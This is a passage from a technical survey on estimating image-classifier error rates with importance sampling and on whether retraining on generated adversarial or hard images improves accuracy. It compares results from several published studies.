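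Importance sampling needs fewer images. It deliberately draws more of those likely to cause errors and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ now be the density of image $x$ under the data distribution, $q(x)$ its density under the distribution that the tester actually draws from, and $e(x)$ equal to 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimated error rate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, e(x_i).$$

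*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) uses this formula to estimate how often trained agents fail. If the tester draws an error 50 times as often as it really occurs, each draw counts as one-fiftieth of an error.

Suppose 1% of real photographs are foggy, and the classifier errs on 5% of foggy photographs and 0.05% of clear ones. Its true error rate is almost exactly 0.1%. A tester makes half of the images foggy and sees an error rate of about 2.5%. In the correction, each error in fog gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and each error in clear weather a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. The weighted average is

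$$0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.0005 \times 1.98 \approx 0.001,$$

which is the true 0.1%.

The formula gives the right answer on average, provided that $q$ is never zero where real errors occur. Searches that return only the first or nearest error break this condition, because they never return most of the others. The ideal $q$ would draw only errors, each in proportion to its real probability, and the estimate would then have no variance, but constructing it requires already knowing the error rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that approximating this $q$ requires many examples of failures.

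The main obstacle for photographs is that nobody knows $p$. The other density, $q$, is also hard to get. A GAN produces images without computing their probability. Some other generative models can compute a density, but guidance and search change the distribution at every step, so the original model's density no longer applies. Even computed densities may be as misleading as the Glow model's were for photographs of house numbers, and a few badly wrong weights can make the whole sum meaningless.

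Rendered scenes don't have this problem. Madan and colleagues drew their camera and lighting settings uniformly from fixed ranges, so $p$ is known exactly, and a normal distribution centred on the settings of an error that CMA-Search found would be part of a suitable $q$. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses an "operational likelihood model" as $p$, which gives the likelihood of each operating condition. Such a model is feasible for a dozen camera and lamp settings, but not for every pixel of a photograph.

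For a generator, one can avoid calculating densities by drawing from its ordinary output and keeping each draw with a known probability. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* does this with a network that predicts failures. RiskyDiff's screening network, which predicts errors from CLIP codes, could serve the same purpose. Suppose the program draws a million codes and the network flags 10,000. The program keeps one in ten of the flagged codes and one in 100 of the rest, and generates 10,900 pictures without adversarial guidance. If people confirm 90 errors among the first group and one among the second, the estimated rate is

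$$\frac{90 \times 10 + 1 \times 100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.1\%.$$

With these numbers, the estimate's typical error is less than half what it would be with 10,900 random pictures. But this is still an estimate of the error rate on that generator's pictures, not on photographs.

Wiles and colleagues measured error rates on generated images by plain sampling, using up to 9.1 million images for one caption. They note that such measurements could support guarantees about the classifier if the generator matched the true distribution of images. Imagen does not match it. For example, about 9% of the crayfish it generates are blue, while by one estimate only one in 10,000 real crayfish is.

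A tester could correct for this by weighting descriptions instead of images. If $r(z)$ is the error rate on pictures that fit description $z$, such as "a blue crayfish", and $p(z)$ is the share of real photographs that fit it, then the overall rate is

$$\sum_z p(z)\, r(z),$$

where the descriptions must cover every photograph without overlapping. People or a captioning model can estimate $p(z)$ from a random sample of photographs, which is much easier than estimating the density of an image. The generator then only has to supply $r(z)$ for scenes too rare to photograph in quantity. This works only if the classifier errs equally often on generated and real pictures that fit the same description, and the lighters with flames, at 42% and 2.6%, show how badly that assumption can fail.

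## Whether training on the generated errors improves the classifier

If a classifier labels jeeps in snow "snowplow" because it has seen too few examples, adding correctly labelled generated images of them to its training set should reduce the mistake on real photographs too. If the errors come from a quirk of the generator, the same training will only teach the classifier to cope with that quirk. Retraining can therefore help test whether the errors also occur on real photographs, but the result is hard to interpret because training on generated images can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the errors.

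### Three results that papers call an improvement

Papers report three different things as an improvement:

- The same search finds fewer errors in the retrained classifier.
- Accuracy rises on ordinary test images.
- Accuracy rises on images from a new domain, such as sketches for a classifier trained on paintings.

A drop in the search's success rate is the weakest evidence that the classifier has improved, because it may have learned only what this generator's images look like. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) shows that high accuracy on generated images may not carry over to real ones. An ImageNet classifier trained only on one diffusion model's images got 99.7% of those images right but only 43.8% of real test photographs, compared with 57.7% for a classifier trained on real photographs.

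Ordinary test accuracy is better evidence, but rare mistakes barely affect it. Accuracy in a new domain is the most relevant measure for someone looking for distant errors, but it can also rise simply because the generator can already produce images from that domain.

### Early experiments with GANs

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that training on unrestricted adversarial examples made classifiers more accurate on real images. Their attack changes StyleGAN's style codes, or the noise it adds for fine detail, in small gradient steps until the classifier errs. To avoid unrealistic pictures, they kept only images that fooled the classifier in fewer than ten steps. They then trained on equal numbers of real and adversarial images.

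Training on the generated errors raised accuracy on photographs of ten kinds of scene from 88.9% to 89.5%, and on images from the same attack from 0% to 78.4%. A later version of the work, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), added a test in a new domain. For a classifier that learned to tell cars from cats on one photograph collection, the training raised accuracy on ImageNet's cars and cats from 91.4% to 92.0%.

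Wrong labels probably did not affect these results much, since majority votes of crowd workers matched the intended label for 99.2% of the adversarial images. StyleGAN was also trained on the same collections of scenes and faces, so it added less outside information than a generator trained on the whole web would. But Poursaeed and colleagues did not compare their images with an equal number of ordinary StyleGAN images, so the gain may come from extra data of any kind. The gain is also small, half the difference between the two accuracies that the 2019 paper reports for the original scene classifier (87.7% and 88.9%).

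Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on images from the GAN attack by Song and colleagues instead reduced accuracy on real handwritten digits from 99.5% to 98.2%, although it raised accuracy on the attack's own images from 12.8% to 84.5%. They attribute the drop to poor image quality. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since some of the attack's images don't show the requested digit.

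In 2019, Dunn and colleagues tested whether retraining a classifier stops a generator that can adapt to it. In each round, they tuned a fresh copy of their GAN for 5,000 steps against the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training data, and trained the classifier until it got nearly all of those images right. The newly tuned generator reached a success rate above 80% in the first few rounds, and it could still fool the classifier after 30 rounds and about 2.4 million added images. The same kind of training quickly defeated the attack by Song and colleagues, which uses a fixed generator.

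So a classifier that resists the old search may still be vulnerable to a new one, as Madan and colleagues also found when they retrained on errors in an artificial task. It is less clear what kind of errors Dunn and colleagues' generator was still producing in round 30, because they collected human labels only for attacks on other classifiers. A generator that can no longer fool the classifier with readable digits can still fool it with unreadable ones.

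### RiskyDiff's retraining results

Yu and colleagues retrained four classifiers on each of three datasets, adding 12,000 RiskyDiff images to CIFAR-100, 840 to PACS and 7,200 to NICO++. They did not retrain on ImageNet. The PACS classifiers trained on paintings, and the new domains were photographs, cartoons and sketches. For NICO++, the new domains were outdoor and water scenes.

They compared training on RiskyDiff's images with training on images from two other attacks, training on plain images from RiskyDiff's generator, Stable-unCLIP, and using Mixup, an older technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four classifiers.

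| Added to training | CIFAR-100 | PACS, same domain | PACS, new domains | NICO++, same domains | NICO++, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | +0.5 | +0.9 | −2.1 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Plain Stable-unCLIP images | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| AdvDiffuser | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| AdvDiff | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| RiskyDiff | +1.1 | +1.6 | +5.3 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

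RiskyDiff did best in every column. On CIFAR-100, plain images gave about half of its gain, so at most the other half is due to how RiskyDiff chooses and steers its images. On PACS and NICO++, plain images helped little, and RiskyDiff's advantage over them is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Mixup, which needs no generator, achieved more than half of RiskyDiff's gain on the new domains of NICO++.

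The errors themselves probably did not produce these gains. If they had, sets with more errors should have produced larger gains. On PACS, ResNet-50 misclassified 57% of the images made for it and gained 3.7 points in the new domains, while EfficientNet-B2 misclassified only 20% and gained 6.5. On CIFAR-100, AdvDiffuser's images were misclassified 77% to 83% of the time, almost as often as RiskyDiff's, but training on them did not help.

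Unlike plain generation, RiskyDiff also draws its image codes from a distribution fitted to real validation photographs, which may make its pictures more like the real data whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. If Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on the same validation photographs, the same-domain gains may also be too high.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to conformity, but they never retrained on only the images with the highest conformity scores, or on images made without the conformity term. Wrong labels could explain the accuracy losses with AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser, and so could hidden perturbations, because training on perturbed images can reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. In Poursaeed and colleagues' experiments, the scene classifier trained on standard perturbation attacks scored only 81.2% on real photographs.

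### Selected images against the same number of unselected ones

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, ran a cleaner comparison. They used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have over 1,000 photographs and others as few as five, and filled every class up to 1,300 with generated images. The generator, prompts and number of images stayed the same, and only the signal from the classifier changed. One signal, as in RiskyDiff, was the classifier's loss. Another was its entropy,

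$$H = -\sum_{y} f(y \mid x)\,\log f(y \mid x),$$

which is high when it spreads its confidence over many classes.

| Signal from the classifier | Accuracy, all classes (%) | Accuracy, classes with under 20 photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Loss | 62.2 | 54.8 |
| Entropy | 65.7 | 57.7 |

Selection therefore helps beyond the effect of extra data. Guiding the generator towards images with high loss is the direct way to look for errors, but it helped much less than guiding it towards images the classifier is unsure about. One likely reason is that the loss can keep rising as a picture turns into something else. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024) had this problem with pictures from wildlife cameras in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*. When they optimised prompts to raise the loss, the generator sometimes put an elephant next to a giraffe, so "giraffe"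 was no longer the only correct label. They switched from loss to entropy for that dataset.

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether errors help when they have little to do with the test images. They trained a classifier on waterbirds that always appeared on water and landbirds that always appeared on land, then tested it on all combinations of bird and background. Prompts optimised only to fool the classifier produced images in strange styles. With a small number of added images, these prompts did about as well as the plain prompt "nature", and with more images they did worse. Prompts also optimised to match a description of the test images produced waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the combinations missing from training. When few images were added, these images improved the classifier more than images from any other method.

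Yeo and colleagues then swapped the generated images between two classifiers to test whether each must be trained on its own errors to improve. The table gives accuracy on pictures from new wildlife cameras.

| Added images | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Made using ResNet-50's errors | 84.0 | 72.6 |
| Made using ViT-B-16's errors | 83.9 | 77.2 |

Their conclusion that the images suit the classifier they were made for holds for the ViT but not for ResNet-50, which did equally well with the ViT's images. Unlike the plain prompts, these searches also used 256 unlabelled pictures from the test cameras, so the 11-point gain for ResNet-50 is not due to the errors alone.

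Choosing which training images to generate variants of can also help, even without a search for errors. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) generated variants of only the 30% to 40% of training images that a network was slow to learn. This worked better than generating variants of every image. Repeating the slow-to-learn images more than once, instead of generating variants of them, could reduce accuracy because the network then memorises their incidental details.

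Selecting too strongly for difficult images can make a classifier less accurate. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers only on generated images, and whenever progress stalled, it added images for which the classifier's predictions had high entropy. On 100 ImageNet classes, 400,000 images chosen this way matched the best result from 3 million unguided ones. But accuracy fell again when the guidance was too strong, probably because it produced harmful outliers. Searches for classifier errors usually aim for such extreme images.

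### Knowledge from the generator's own training data

A generator trained on billions of web images can supply pictures of things that the classifier's training set lacks. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) measures the effect using a ten-class training set with only 100 different cats. A classifier trained on this set recognised 22% of test cats. Adding cats from a pretrained diffusion model raised this to 69%, close to the 71% from a balanced set of real images. Adding cats from a diffusion model trained on the same 100 cats raised it only to 30%. Most of the gain therefore came from what the pretrained model had learned from other images, though adding cats from another kind of generator trained on the same 100 cats raised recognition to 43%.

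Comparing selected with unselected images from one generator partly controls for this, because both sets draw on the same knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the generator was necessary. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested that in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* by comparing generated images with real ones retrieved from LAION-2B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning CLIP on 139,000 generated images of aircraft raised its accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Across five tasks, retrieved images always did at least as well as generated ones, which sometimes reduced accuracy.

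Geng and colleagues did not select images for error, and they point out that generators may be more useful for combinations missing from the generators' training data. For a distant error, there may be few real pictures to retrieve. But none of the experiments that retrain on generated errors compares them with retrieved real images, so the results are not evidence that a generated jeep in snow improves the classifier more than a photograph of one.

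The generator's training data also affects how well a classifier does in new domains. The 2025 classifier by Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, trained without any real photographs, scored 57.2% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. A classifier trained on real ImageNet photographs scored 44.6%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the classifier trained on real photographs did better, scoring 82.6% against 55.1%. An earlier classifier trained on 64 million unguided generated images had already reached 52.5% on ImageNet-R, so most of the advantage there comes from using a generator trained on plenty of art.

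### Why real errors may not lead to an improvement

Suppose a classifier makes a particular mistake on one photograph in 10,000. Eliminating that mistake would raise test accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Yu and colleagues, accuracy often varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points between runs with different random seeds, so a gain that small would be lost in the variation. Detecting it would require testing on real photographs of the kind of scene where the mistake occurs.

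An average can also hide a large gain in one place and small losses elsewhere. On NICO++, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each combination of object and setting. With plain generated images, overall accuracy was 86.0% and accuracy on the worst combination was 32.7%. With entropy guidance, the figures were 85.3% and 49.2%. Someone who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that the guided images had done slight harm. (The guided images also used real photographs as prompts, so guidance may not deserve all the credit.)

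Training can also fail for practical reasons. Only a third of the apparent errors that Maryam and colleagues collected showed the intended class, so about two thirds of the labels would be doubtful if a classifier were trained on all of them. The generated images may also differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the error. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) found that images from an unmodified diffusion model differed markedly in resolution from CIFAR-100's tiny photographs, and that fine-tuning the model narrowed the gap.

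A classifier may learn the added examples without learning what they have in common, as happened when Alcorn and colleagues trained a network on objects in odd poses.
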